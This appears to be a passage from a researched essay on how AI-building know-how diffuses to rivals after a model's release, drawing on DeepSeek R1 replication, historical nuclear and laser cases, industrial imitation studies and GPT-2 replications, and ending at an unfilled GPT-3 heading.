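# Does the knowledge of how to build a powerful AI spread after release, even when its makers do not teach it?

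## What does a released AI system tell other developers, and what does it leave out?

The diffusion of AI know-how is the spread of the ability to build an AI system from its first developer to other developers. The system itself can spread much faster. Millions of people use chatbots, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run certain models, but very few of these people could build one. A handful of companies build the frontier models, the most capable ones publicly known at a given time. How long their lead lasts depends partly on what outsiders can learn from their products.

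### How developers make a large model

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of calculations whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The architecture is the plan for these calculations, including the number of layers, their width, and how information moves between them. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer, which includes a mechanism for picking out the parts of the input that matter most at each step.

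The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a model. They first collect text and other data, remove duplicates and harmful material, and decide how much of each kind to use. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each round of mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards the attempts that succeed. This method suits mathematics and programming because software can check many of the answers. Developers have used it to train reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before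 they answer. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in all these stages of training. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training produces a file of weights that fits a particular architecture. The recipe is everything a developer would need to reproduce that file from scratch: architecture, data, training procedure, settings and engineering practice. Know-how is the ability to carry out a recipe, including the parts nobody has written down.

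*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Of these, 34 concern the making of the model, and they give a sense of how much a recipe contains. Twelve cover where the data came from, three how the company processed it, and five what it consisted of. Nine cover computing, three cover training stages, objectives and code, and two cover cost and staff organisation. A rival does not need some of the answers, such as water consumption, but would have to find many of the others by experiment. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data and training compute were among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The researchers changed the questions and added companies between the two editions, so the averages are not strictly comparable. Some firms did withdraw information,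 however. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

### What each form of release discloses

"Release" can mean anything from a staged demonstration to a public archive of weights, data and code. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, while anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Any release that outsiders hear about provides at least an existence proof, which shows that something can be done but not necessarily how.

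| Form of release | Example | Capability? | Proof that it is possible? | Design? | Recipe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | A model its developer has not announced | No | No, unless word gets out | No | No |
| Demonstration | OpenAI's unreleased model that solved mathematical olympiad problems in 2025 | No | Yes, if outsiders trust the test | No | No |
| Paid service | Claude 4 | Yes, on the developer's terms | Yes | Only what the developer chooses to publish | No |
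| Service that shows the model's reasoning | DeepSeek R1 on DeepSeek's own site | Yes, on the developer's terms | Yes, with worked examples | Only what the developer chooses to publish | No, but rivals can train on the visible reasoning |
| Open weights | Llama 4 | Yes, as a file | Yes | Yes | Traces |
| Open weights with a technical report | DeepSeek R1 as a download | Yes, as a file | Yes | Yes, with explanations | In part |
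| Full release with data and code | Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM | Yes, as a file | Yes | Yes | Most of what anyone can write down |

Few models are as open as those in the last row. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists those three model families as examples of the most open ones in existence. Wan and colleagues found that, among the companies in the transparency index that offer open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models have far more influence, averaged 30. Those totals also cover matters such as usage policies, so they are only a loose measure of how secretive companies are about how they build their models.

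People who use a paid AI service learn prompts and working methods. Tshilidzi Marwala, in the United Nations University's *The Hidden Technology Transfer in the Age of AI Conversations* (2026), points out that users carry these from one company's model to another's within minutes. He contrasts them with drivers, who cannot easily pass the engineering inside their cars to a rival manufacturer. But prompts and working methods are knowledge about using a model. Marwala adds that the skill of developing one remains mainly with a few large firms, and in that respect chatbot users are in much the same position as drivers.

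### Why having the weights does not teach anyone to train the model

An open-weight release almost necessarily reveals the model's architecture. The file consists of large grids of numbers, and to run it a user needs code that specifies how the grids fit together. With both, outsiders can run the model, inspect it and train it further. The release need not include the training code. Meta's Llama models come with code for running them but not for training them, which is one reason the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not count them as open source. The weights result from an enormous number of small adjustments, but the file does not list the texts that caused those adjustments, the settings used, or the runs that the developer abandoned.

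Other developers can recover some of what a release leaves out. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes a way to select text from a large public collection that can substitute for a model's undisclosed fine-tuning data (the data used in later, more specialised training). Models trained on the substitute sometimes performed nearly as well as the original.

Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, went after the proportions of the mix. Their method needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning. It blends the two to imitate the missing stages in between,

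θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ(before) + α · θ(after),

with α rising from near 0 to near 1 in 15 steps. At each step the researchers take sample texts of known category and calculate how strongly training on each would have pushed the weights towards the finished model. Categories that push harder probably made up more of the data. A small network, trained on mixes that the researchers made themselves, converts the pushes into estimated shares. For the model BERT the estimates were off by about 5 percentage points per category on average, against 15 for simply guessing equal shares; for GPT-2 they were off by about 10. These are small models from 2018 and 2019, each fine-tuned on only 5,000 examples, and the researchers could sample from the same pool the training data came from. A company trying to reconstruct the pretraining data of a frontier model has none of those advantages.

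A technical report narrows the gap further, and DeepSeek's R1 shows by how much. The Chinese developer released this reasoning model in January 2025, with open weights and a report on the method. In one experiment, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba, and reached 47 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. *DAPO*, published in March 2025, reports that a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University got 30 per cent with the same base model and the published algorithm.

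The algorithm has the model write a group of answers to each problem and then reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. The team found several ways this goes wrong in practice. If all sixteen answers are right, or all are wrong, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the team discarded such problems and drew new ones. That change alone raised the score from 42 to 50. Another difficulty came from the cap on how far a single update can raise the probability of a word. With the usual cap of 1.2 times, a word with a 1 per cent chance can rise only to 1.2 per cent, so unusual lines of reasoning never become likely. The team raised the cap to 1.28. With these and a few similar changes, they passed DeepSeek's result in half the training steps.

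The team suspected that the R1 report had omitted critical details. That seems likely, though the team also used its own set of training problems, which may account for some of the initial shortfall. Nobody outside DeepSeek can tell whether its engineers used the same fixes. A follower, meaning a developer that reaches a capability after another has shown it, may end up with a working recipe that differs from the original. The team also published its code and data, so others could build on the work without having to search for the fixes themselves. Hugging Face's *Open R1* project similarly aimed to rebuild the parts of the R1 pipeline that DeepSeek kept back; its page describes it as a work in progress.

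Even a better report would leave out tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or personal contact and find hard to put into words. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models, is unusually frank about this kind of knowledge. Its engineers complain that published reports "only show what worked". While training SmolLM3, a small model, on 11 trillion tokens (fragments of text), they restarted the run after the first trillion and tracked down a subtle bug in the code that splits the model across chips. They say that people learn to train models by doing it, and they expect a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model a year. But they also describe how much newcomers inherit. Alibaba's first Qwen models started from the architecture of Meta's Llama, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 started from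 DeepSeek-V3's. In each case, the borrower got years of other people's debugging along with the design.

### The prediction and its rivals

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded Safe Superintelligence, made a version of this prediction in November 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what would follow if one company worked out how to build an AI that learns on the job as people do. Sutskever thought the release would not reveal the method, "but it will be clear that something different is possible, and that is information". He expected other companies to try to figure out how it works and to produce something similar "after some amount of time", as had happened after earlier advances. He did not say how much time, so the claim that it takes months or years goes beyond what he said. He also had a new idea in mind rather than a bigger version of an old one. *Highlights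 from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he regards 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and the years from 2026 as another age of research.

The prediction combines three claims, and some could be true while others are false. The first is that a release does not teach the recipe. This would be false if outsiders with enough chips could rebuild a system directly from what the release contains. They nearly can with a full release, and they plainly cannot with a closed service. When the release is weights with a report, the ByteDance and Tsinghua result suggests that outsiders can get most of the way to rebuilding the system but then have to do real research.

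The second claim is that the know-how spreads even if a system's makers do not teach it. Years of failure by well-funded rivals would count against this claim. A rival that matches the system's test scores gives it only limited support, because a developer can match a capability without learning how to produce it. The rival may have downloaded or stolen the weights, or used distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. The evidence would be stronger if the rival trained a comparable system from scratch and could do it again.

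The third claim, that the spread is gradual, is about the lag between the first release of a capability and a follower's match. The UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). That figure compares what the models can do and does not show when anyone learned to build them.

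Some people doubt the prediction because they expect the secret to hold. Hugging Face recalls that at the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, its staff feared a few industry labs would lock the knowledge away. Patel raised an economic version of this worry with Sutskever, suggesting that a model that learns from every job it does might improve so quickly that its owner keeps all the gains, whatever rivals understand about it. Sutskever called the argument valid. He replied with a strong intuition against it, which is a weak rebuttal, and with the better evidence of earlier releases.

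Patel also raised the opposite possibility, that the product would make the method clear to everyone and the knowledge would spread almost immediately. This is most plausible when the advance is a single algorithmic idea that other engineers can learn in an afternoon once they have guessed it, and much less plausible when the advance required years of data work.

A third camp thinks the know-how was already widespread before any release. They argue that AI techniques tend to be simple once someone has found them, and that computing power keeps getting cheaper. The range of plausible designs has narrowed and many engineers can see it, so nobody needs to know the exact design in advance. For example, informed outsiders could already list candidate ways to keep an AI on course through a very long task, including summarising earlier work, giving the model a memory it can write to, training it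 on longer tasks, and periodically updating its weights from its experience. Some of those outsiders say they saw the outlines of today's systems by 2020 or 2021. If one well-funded group finds the combination that works, others with similar money should find it fairly soon, even without help.

On this view leaks and copying only speed things up. One rough ranking of the accelerants, from the largest effect to the smallest, goes:

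1. theft, leakage or deliberate release of trained models and training algorithms
2. distillation from services that outsiders can query
3. cheaper computing power
4. more data, some of it cheap or public
5. technical details in papers and blog posts
6. conversation and rumour at conferences and parties
7. experts who change employers

The order is a judgement unsupported by measurements, and it ranks different kinds of things together. A stolen or distilled model gives its new owner the capability, and cheaper chips give developers the means to train, but neither provides the knowledge of how to build a powerful model. Published details, conversations and staff moves spread that knowledge most directly, but they are at the bottom of the list.

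The argument is weakest in the step from a shortlist of designs to a working one. Even with the name of the algorithm, its equations and the same base model, the ByteDance and Tsinghua team fell 17 points short on their first run. But they closed that gap within about two months of R1's release, which is roughly what one would expect if the knowledge was already in the field. To separate this view from Sutskever's, we would need to know when followers began their own work on a capability. If many were well advanced before the first release, they learned little from it, and the date each caught up should depend mainly on when they could afford the chips.

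## How much can a rival work out from knowing that something is possible?

Knowing that something is possible can help a rival even without an explanation of how it was done. It gives the rival a reason to look for the method and may also give it a better idea of where to look. An invented example puts numbers on both effects.

### A search among eight approaches

Suppose a company can think of eight ways to build a new capability. Each costs $50m and takes three months to try, and the company tries them one after another. If the capability is achievable, exactly one of the eight works, but the company doesn't know which. Success is worth $1bn.

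Before anyone has shown that it can be done, the company puts the chance that the capability is within reach at 30 per cent. If it is, the search ends after 4.5 trials on average, the mean of the numbers from one to eight. If it isn't, the company pays for all eight trials and gets nothing. The expected number of trials is therefore

0.3 × 4.5 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.95,

at a cost of $347.5m. The expected prize is 30 per cent of $1bn, or $300m, so the company does not start. Trying one approach and then giving up would be no better, because the first trial costs $50m and has only a 3.75 per cent chance of winning the $1bn.

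Then a competitor releases a system with the capability. The chance of success is now 1, and the company should expect to run 4.5 trials on average, which would cost $225m and take 13.5 months. That is well below the $1bn payoff, so the company starts. If the release also lets outsiders rule out all but two approaches, the average falls to 1.5 trials, which would cost $75m and take 4.5 months.

Certainty that the capability is possible changes the company's motive, but it does not speed up a search that was going to succeed anyway, which takes 4.5 trials on average both before and after the release. Only the narrower list of approaches shortens the search. A narrower list can also supply the motive without proof that the capability is possible. A company that still gave the capability a 30 per cent chance, but had only two approaches left to try, would expect to spend $92.5m for the same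 $300m.

The news matters most to companies that doubted the thing was possible. With these numbers, the search is worth starting once a company puts the chance that it is possible above about 34 per cent. A company that already put the chance at 50 per cent would have started before the release, so the news would not change its plans.

The example leaves out a good deal, and some of it is easy to put back:

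| The rival's situation | Expected trials | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release, and a 30 per cent chance | 6.95 | $347.5m | 20.9 months |
| Release, eight approaches open | 4.5 | $225m | 13.5 months |
| Release, two approaches open | 1.5 | $75m | 4.5 months |
| As above, but the clue is wrong one time in five | 2.3 | $115m | 6.9 months |
| Release, all eight approaches tried at once | 8 | $400m | 3 months |
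| Release, eight approaches open, but the team bungles the right one half the time | 12.5 | $625m | 37.5 months |

A rich company can run its trials in parallel. Once it knows that one of them will work, it can spend $400m, get the answer in three months and still gain much more than it spent. Clues then save it money but hardly any time. A misleading clue leads the company to try the wrong two approaches first, but a clue that is right four times in five is still worth having.

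Skill makes the biggest difference. In the last row, a failed trial no longer rules out an approach, because the team may have carried it out badly, so the team has to go through the list repeatedly. A company without an existence proof would probably not start the list again, because one full round of failures would have cut its estimate from 30 per cent to about 18. A company that has seen the system working knows that it failed because of its own mistakes.

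The $1bn is also generous to a follower, which usually has to share the market with whoever got there first.

### The four-minute mile

People in the AI industry like to compare fast imitation to the four-minute mile, but fewer runners quickly followed Roger Bannister than the usual story suggests. In that story, everyone thought the feat impossible until Bannister managed it in May 1954, and many runners soon followed because the mental barrier was gone. Some inspirational websites say that 24 did it within a year. According to Bring Back the Mile, a campaign whose website carries the opening of The Science of Running's *The Roger Bannister Effect* (2017), John Landy of Australia was the only other man to break four minutes in 1954. Three more did it in 1955, all in the same race, and after two and a half years the total was ten.

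The story of the four-minute mile is compelling because the previous record of 4:01.4, set by Gunder Hägg of Sweden in July 1945, had stood for nearly nine years. But records also stalled at other distances, where there was no famous barrier to blame. Hägg was also the first man to run 5,000 metres in under 14 minutes, and no rush of other runners followed him. According to The Science of Running, his 13:58.2 stood for 12 years, until Emil Zátopek took one second off it in 1954. The article attributes the stagnation to the war, and the later progress to the return of normal competition and more modern training.

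The contenders for the first four-minute mile do not seem to have needed proof that it was possible, either. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A mile and a milestone*, elite runners and track experts generally expected Bannister, Landy or the American Wes Santee to run one. EBSCO's account of the race notes that many people remained sceptical, but most of them could not have come close to running a four-minute mile themselves. AI releases may have a similar effect, probably changing the minds of investors and ministers more than those of engineers at the nearest rival.

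Landy is the best evidence for the popular version of the four-minute mile story. In December 1953 he ran 4:02.0, a tenth of a second faster than he had managed a year earlier, and told reporters, as quoted in National Review, that the four-minute mile was "beyond my capabilities". About six weeks after Bannister broke four minutes, Landy did too. The news may have helped, but Landy had kept training despite his pessimism, and he ran the time soon after reaching Europe, where Bannister had expected him to do it.

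Even if belief did matter to runners, the comparison covers only half of the search. A runner who hears about Bannister does not have to choose among eight approaches, because everyone could see how he had done it.

### What Soviet physicists learned from the bomb

The atomic bomb is a better test, because outsiders lacked the method. On 6 August 1945 the Soviet leadership learned that such a bomb worked, that a country could afford to build one and that an aircraft could carry it. Five days later the US government published an official history of the project, the Smyth Report. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought publication was safe because he cared most about the advanced technical secrets. His critics in the government thought a general outline would save a rival more time than those secrets would. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay drawing on the work of several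 historians, quotes Michael Gordin's verdict that the critics were "more right than wrong".

The Smyth Report gave the principle of the simplest bomb, a gun that fires one piece of uranium into another. It also described in general terms how the Americans had produced fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes. It left out implosion, a harder design in which a shell of explosives squeezes a core until the chain reaction starts. Even so, Gordin writes that Soviet officials used the report as a guide to methods of separating uranium, as "a checklist of problems that needed to be solved", and as a textbook for the thousands of engineers they drafted. The gaps also narrowed the search, in almost exactly the sense of the example, because a route that the Americans had not mentioned probably had not worked.

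The timing of the Soviet bomb project shows the effect on motive. Soviet spies sent reports from the British and American projects during the war, so Soviet leaders had much of the method before Hiroshima. But they were largely unconvinced, and the historian David Holloway says they paid the reports too little attention. The Soviet project stayed small during the war, and the all-out effort began only after Hiroshima, in 1945.

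Spies then supplied much of what Smyth had omitted. They passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, including two separate descriptions of the implosion bomb. The implosion design was especially valuable because the Western Allies had bought up most of the world's good uranium ore. The ore left to the Soviet Union was good enough for making plutonium, but plutonium does not work in a gun bomb. The second description made an American hoax less likely, which mattered because the leaders of the Soviet project had reason to think they would be executed if a test failed.

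With all this help, the Soviet Union carried out its first test on 29 August 1949, four years after the drawings arrived. The whole American project had taken slightly less time, as Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi emphasize in a 1995 article on weapons design, reprinted as a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, said that the stolen information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work". He had asked for 70 people but needed many times that number.

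Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them, which would mean they saved two or three years. Gordin doubts that the spies saved any time, because the Soviet team checked everything so laboriously, but he grants that they removed a lot of uncertainty. The essay sides with Holloway, sensibly arguing that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, but admits that his figure looks like a subjective guess. On either view, the project would have succeeded without the spies, and most of the four years went on work that drawings could not replace.

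The British had an even better start in one respect, because more than twenty of their scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Some of them helped write, from memory, a manual for duplicating the bomb. They could list its parts, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. Whatever the team tried, the blocks of shaped explosive shrank unevenly in their moulds, and the team eventually filled the gaps with PVC tape. Britain took five years to build its bomb, partly because it had less money for fissile material and other departments would not release their skilled staff.

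The dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi collected give the following intervals:

| Country | Start of programme | First atomic test | Years taken | First hydrogen bomb test | Years after first atomic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 | 8 |
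| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | 1967 | 3 |

Every follower took longer than the United States to build its first atomic bomb, probably because each had to build its plants for fissile material with fewer resources or after a ruinous war. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that nobody can separate the time spent on those plants from the time spent on design. Three of the four followers, however, moved from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb faster than the Americans had. By then they had laboratories, staff and experience of their own. A company that has already trained several large models is in a similar position when a rival demonstrates something new.

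A rival that already knows something is possible can still learn from who achieves it. French physicists had known since 1945 that an atomic bomb was possible, but many people in France thought that only a superpower could build one. The British test of October 1952 undermined that belief, and the French government committed itself to building a bomb in 1954. Likewise, a release by a small AI company can prompt rivals that had ignored a similar release by a large one. Publicity can also matter as much as the result itself, as it seems to have done with imitators of GPT-3.

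### Skills that nobody had written down

Lasers show the effect of missing know-how more clearly than nuclear programmes, which also depend on many other things, from ore to politics. In the late 1960s, laboratories around the world were trying to run gas lasers at higher pressure, which gives a stronger beam, but an electric discharge in dense gas tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this in 1968 by firing very short pulses across the tube instead of along it, and called the result the TEA laser. The laboratory's staff had built it despite being assured that the principle could not possibly work.

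The Canadian government kept the TEA laser secret for two years. Most British researchers first heard of it from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970, about a version in a plywood box. Eighteen months later the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building one. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how each laboratory learned to do it. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

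Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published by then. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. One group built what looked like an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere, but it didn't work and they gave up.

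Researchers kept some of the missing knowledge secret. They told Collins that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But much of the missing knowledge was something the researchers did not know they had. In a *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins describes a builder who has only the circuit diagram, which is correct. He naturally puts the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, but the wire from there to the top electrode is then too long for the laser to work. Anyone who has seen a working laser builds a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

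Unnecessary precision could delay a laboratory as much as missing information. One British laboratory received equations for the shape of its electrodes, thought they had to be machined very precisely, and found the job impossible. Another filed them roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of these methods worked perfectly well, and Collins reckons that a conversation could have saved about six months and £2,000.

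In a later case, rivals did not quite believe the proof. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals could vibrate for an extraordinarily long time. The group claimed quality factors (Q, a measure of how slowly a vibration dies away) of up to 400 million. Laboratories outside Russia that wanted sapphire for gravitational-wave detectors could not get above about 50 million, and some of their staff wondered whether the Russian figures were right. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how a group in Glasgow finally passed 100 million in June 1999, after a week in Moscow and two visits from a Russian experimenter.

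The method is to hang the crystal in a loop of thread while losing as little energy as possible to the thread. The Russians had published the advice to grease the contact points, and had even recommended pork fat, but there was no good way to write down how much to use. The Russian visitor sometimes greased the silk by running it behind his ear or along the bridge of his nose, and the Glasgow notebooks came to record whose grease was on which thread (some people's skin turned out to be too dry). The Glasgow team said they mainly learned patience. They would have accepted a reading after a morning of similar results, but the Russian would go on for days, making tiny changes.

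The Glasgow team was convinced after a few days of watching careful people work in Moscow, and it stayed convinced through months of failure before it succeeded. A physicist quoted by Collins had a similar experience with an older laser, which took so much patience to start that nobody would have believed in it without having seen one run. The physicist said, "Once you know it will go you can do it." Both cases match the last row of the search table, where trials often fail for lack of skill and an existence proof mainly keeps people from stopping too soon.

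Collins attributes only part of the twenty-year delay to missing skill, and an Australian group seems to have repeated the Russian result in July 1999 with a different suspension. His evidence also comes from a few laboratories that he knew well. But he watched people fail even though they had the right diagram, which is more direct evidence than anything in the nuclear record.

For weapons the claim is stronger and the evidence more indirect. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that tacit knowledge is so important to weapons design that if one generation of designers died without successors, the next would have to reinvent much of the craft. They interviewed nearly fifty people from the weapons laboratories. One designer had tried and failed to write everything down in a classified textbook. Others said that a newcomer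 who knew the right physics took five years to become useful. They put the number of good designers in the United States in the late 1980s at about fifty, or perhaps seventy.

The history of Los Alamos supports the same conclusion. In early 1943 the idea of the bomb was essentially complete, and a physicist could explain it to new recruits in five lectures. Robert Oppenheimer had thought the theoretical problems might need three experienced men and about as many younger ones. Within three years the technical staff numbered around 3,000. Most of the difficulty was in the engineering: casting explosives without bubbles, firing dozens of detonators at the same instant, and shaping a metal nobody had handled before.

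There are good reasons to discount some of this. Many of the interviewees opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and a ban looks more dangerous if design depends on judgement that designers can only develop through tests. Most had also worked on highly refined warheads, where small errors matter more than in a crude bomb. A well-known exercise also suggests that design depends less on such experience. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how three newcomers finished a design in 1967 after three years of part-time work, and a weapons designer told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". But they never had to build the bomb, which had been most of the difficulty at Los Alamos.

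The second US weapons laboratory, Livermore, did surprisingly badly at first, even though its staff had access to the Los Alamos files and to ready-made fissile material. It opened in 1952, and its first two bombs, tested in 1953, fizzled. The first was too weak to destroy its own tower. The failures partly reflect ambition, because Livermore had chosen to try a new kind of core instead of copying. Still, it had no successful test until March 1955.

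### How fast industrial technology leaks

Lasers and bombs may be unusually hard to copy. A survey of 100 American firms by the economist Edwin Mansfield suggests that knowledge spreads faster in ordinary industry, though still far from instantly. Rivals generally knew of a company's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and generally had detailed information about how a new product or process worked within about a year.

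Having the information did not make imitation cheap. Mansfield and two colleagues studied what it cost to legally imitate 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. He reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that an imitator spent on average 65 per cent of what the innovator had spent, and took 70 per cent as long. The figures for 14 of the products are the innovators' own estimates, because nobody had copied those products yet. The cost ratio also varied widely. It was either below 40 per cent or above 90 per cent for about half of the products, and for about one in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation. Mansfield traced many of these expensive cases to know-how that the innovator had gained through long experience with related products and that was not in any patent.

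Mansfield measured imitation time from the start of the imitator's own research, which might be long after the product came out, so the 70 per cent is not a lag behind the release. If the innovator needed four years, the imitator would need about 2.8 years from when it began. A rival that started before the release could be on the market within months, while one that waited to see whether the product sold could be many years behind. Patents did little to slow imitation. Rivals imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years, and the patent typically added about 11 per cent to their costs.

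These ratios are quite high compared with the one in the hypothetical search, where cutting the list from eight approaches to two reduces the cost to a third. Cutting it to about five would give a ratio of 65 or 70 per cent. The comparison is rough, because Mansfield's costs include factories and marketing, which an imitator has to pay for however much it knows. A software company has no factory to build, but a developer of large models has a somewhat similar expense in its chips.

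*R&D and Innovation* also reports that Mansfield's firms were more hesitant to send manufacturing processes abroad than to send products, because they found it harder to detect a foreign firm illegally copying a process. An AI training method is a process in this sense. A company that suspects a rival of using its method can compare their chatbots, but it usually can't inspect how the rival's was trained.

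For comparison, *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations between papers to measure how quickly ideas spread through the American economy. The most common delay between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Ideas from universities spread faster, presumably in part because scientists are rewarded for publishing first. AI companies were more in the habit of publishing a few years ago than they are now. These figures measure delays in citation, though, and a firm may use an idea long before it publishes anything that cites it, or without ever citing it.

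### How well these cases carry over to AI

Most of the differences between AI and these older cases should make the know-how spread faster. The work is digital, so one engineer can send another the exact program that ran, with every setting in it. The file holds many of the details that a laser builder could get only from a visit. But it has to get out first, as the ByteDance and Tsinghua team's code did, and it doesn't include the reasons for choosing one setting over another.

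A rival also benefits when it can buy equipment that earlier programmes had to invent. MacKenzie and Spinardi use Iraq as their test of this. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and relevant software from Western companies, and had searched the open literature thoroughly. They think this made building a nuclear weapon easier but did not remove the need for specialised skill. AI developers can rent chips and download free training software much more easily than Iraq could buy a press for shaping explosives, so ready-made tools ought to help them more.

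Small-scale AI tests are quick. The ByteDance and Tsinghua engineers could change one thing, train again and see the score, while a weapons designer might wait years for a test and then see only the combined result of everything that had happened inside the bomb. In the search example, fast trials with clear results shorten the search in every row of the table. The biggest training runs are much slower, and some faults appear only when a run is well under way, as Hugging Face found with SmolLM3.

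Many more people can also do the searching. Los Alamos and Livermore had a few dozen good designers between them, whereas thousands of engineers have trained sizeable language models. These engineers share tools and a vocabulary, which lets them fill gaps in a sparse description. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought a recipient could repair incomplete instructions only if it came from much the same technical culture as the sender.

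A released AI also usually gives rivals better proof of what is possible. Western physicists had to rely for years on claims from Moscow about sapphire, whereas anyone can question a paid chatbot on the day it comes out. A private demonstration is weaker proof because fewer people can test it.

Other features of AI could slow a rival down. Chips play some of the same role as fissile material, so the nuclear dates may suggest that a rival can understand a method and still be unable to afford to use it. Some of the skill also seems hard to pass on in any form. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* singles out research taste, the sense of which problems and directions are worth pursuing, which students pick up by watching an adviser react to their ideas. The essay suggests that spies would find this hard to steal, and it leaves open whether the best researchers at the leading company have much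 more of it than the best at the second.

The answer also depends on what kind of advance the release contains. If the new system is mostly a bigger version of the old one, outsiders who learn its size learn most of the approach, though they still need money and a great deal of tweaking. If it rests on a new idea, as Sutskever expects, it matters far more how much of that idea outsiders can see in the product. The search example assumes that the right approach is already among the rival's eight, but it may not be. When the Canadians announced the TEA laser, a British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind on the more sophisticated version, but Collins reports that the simpler one had apparently never occurred to them.

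## How long did rivals take to match earlier AI systems?

A rival that matches an AI system after a year may have spent the whole year looking for the method. Or it may have ignored the result for ten months and then needed only two. To tell these apart, it helps to divide the lag into steps. A follower has to:

1. decide that the result matters
2. find a method that works
3. obtain the computing power
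4. run the training
5. release the model, or at least announce it

Some followers have done part of this work before the first release, which shortens the lag:

lag = deciding + method + computing power + training + release − head start

A company can order chips while its researchers are still looking for the method, so the steps can overlap and the sum of their lengths is an upper limit. Training is the hardest step to speed up. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a hypothetical company that understands a rival's method on the day of release. The company would still have to launch a training run of perhaps three months, while the rival moved further ahead.

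### GPT-2

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. It published a paper and the model's code but released the weights in stages, smallest version first, because it feared that people would use the model for disinformation. It held back the largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, until November. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, follows the people who tried to build that version themselves before its release.

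Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, was the first to announce that he had replicated GPT-2, in June 2019. He had hardly used the relevant software before and spent about 200 hours on the project during a university vacation. He said OpenAI's code was "basically 80% of what you need", and he had to write the code that fed in the data and ran the training. He thought most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done the same if they had the computing power. But his model was much worse than GPT-2. The lead researcher on a similar model called Grover thought Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little data and probably missed some important settings.

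Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did better with a model they released in August, which generally scored slightly below the largest GPT-2 and above the second largest. They had emailed some of GPT-2's creators for technical advice but got no reply. They used about $500,000 worth of computing to train ten versions with different data and other changes. The best was the first one they tried. Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000.

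Neither project paid for its computing, because Google let both use its chips for free. At the time, those chips were the easiest to use for training a model like GPT-2. Gokaslan believed Google wanted published work that would advertise the chips. Leahy's machines were too small, and he had almost given up when Google offered him a bigger one.

OpenAI's caution encouraged people to copy GPT-2 but discouraged them from releasing their copies. Leahy said the air of danger around the model made copying it more attractive. He decided not to release his weights after a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute persuaded him that AI developers needed a norm of taking their time over risky releases. Hugging Face trained its own version soon after GPT-2 came out and chose not to release a larger model than OpenAI had. The Israeli company AI21 Labs also followed OpenAI's release schedule.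 In August, Nvidia published the code for a model more than five times as large as GPT-2 but withheld the weights. The six months between GPT-2's announcement and the Brown students' release therefore overstate how long the knowledge took to spread.

### GPT-3

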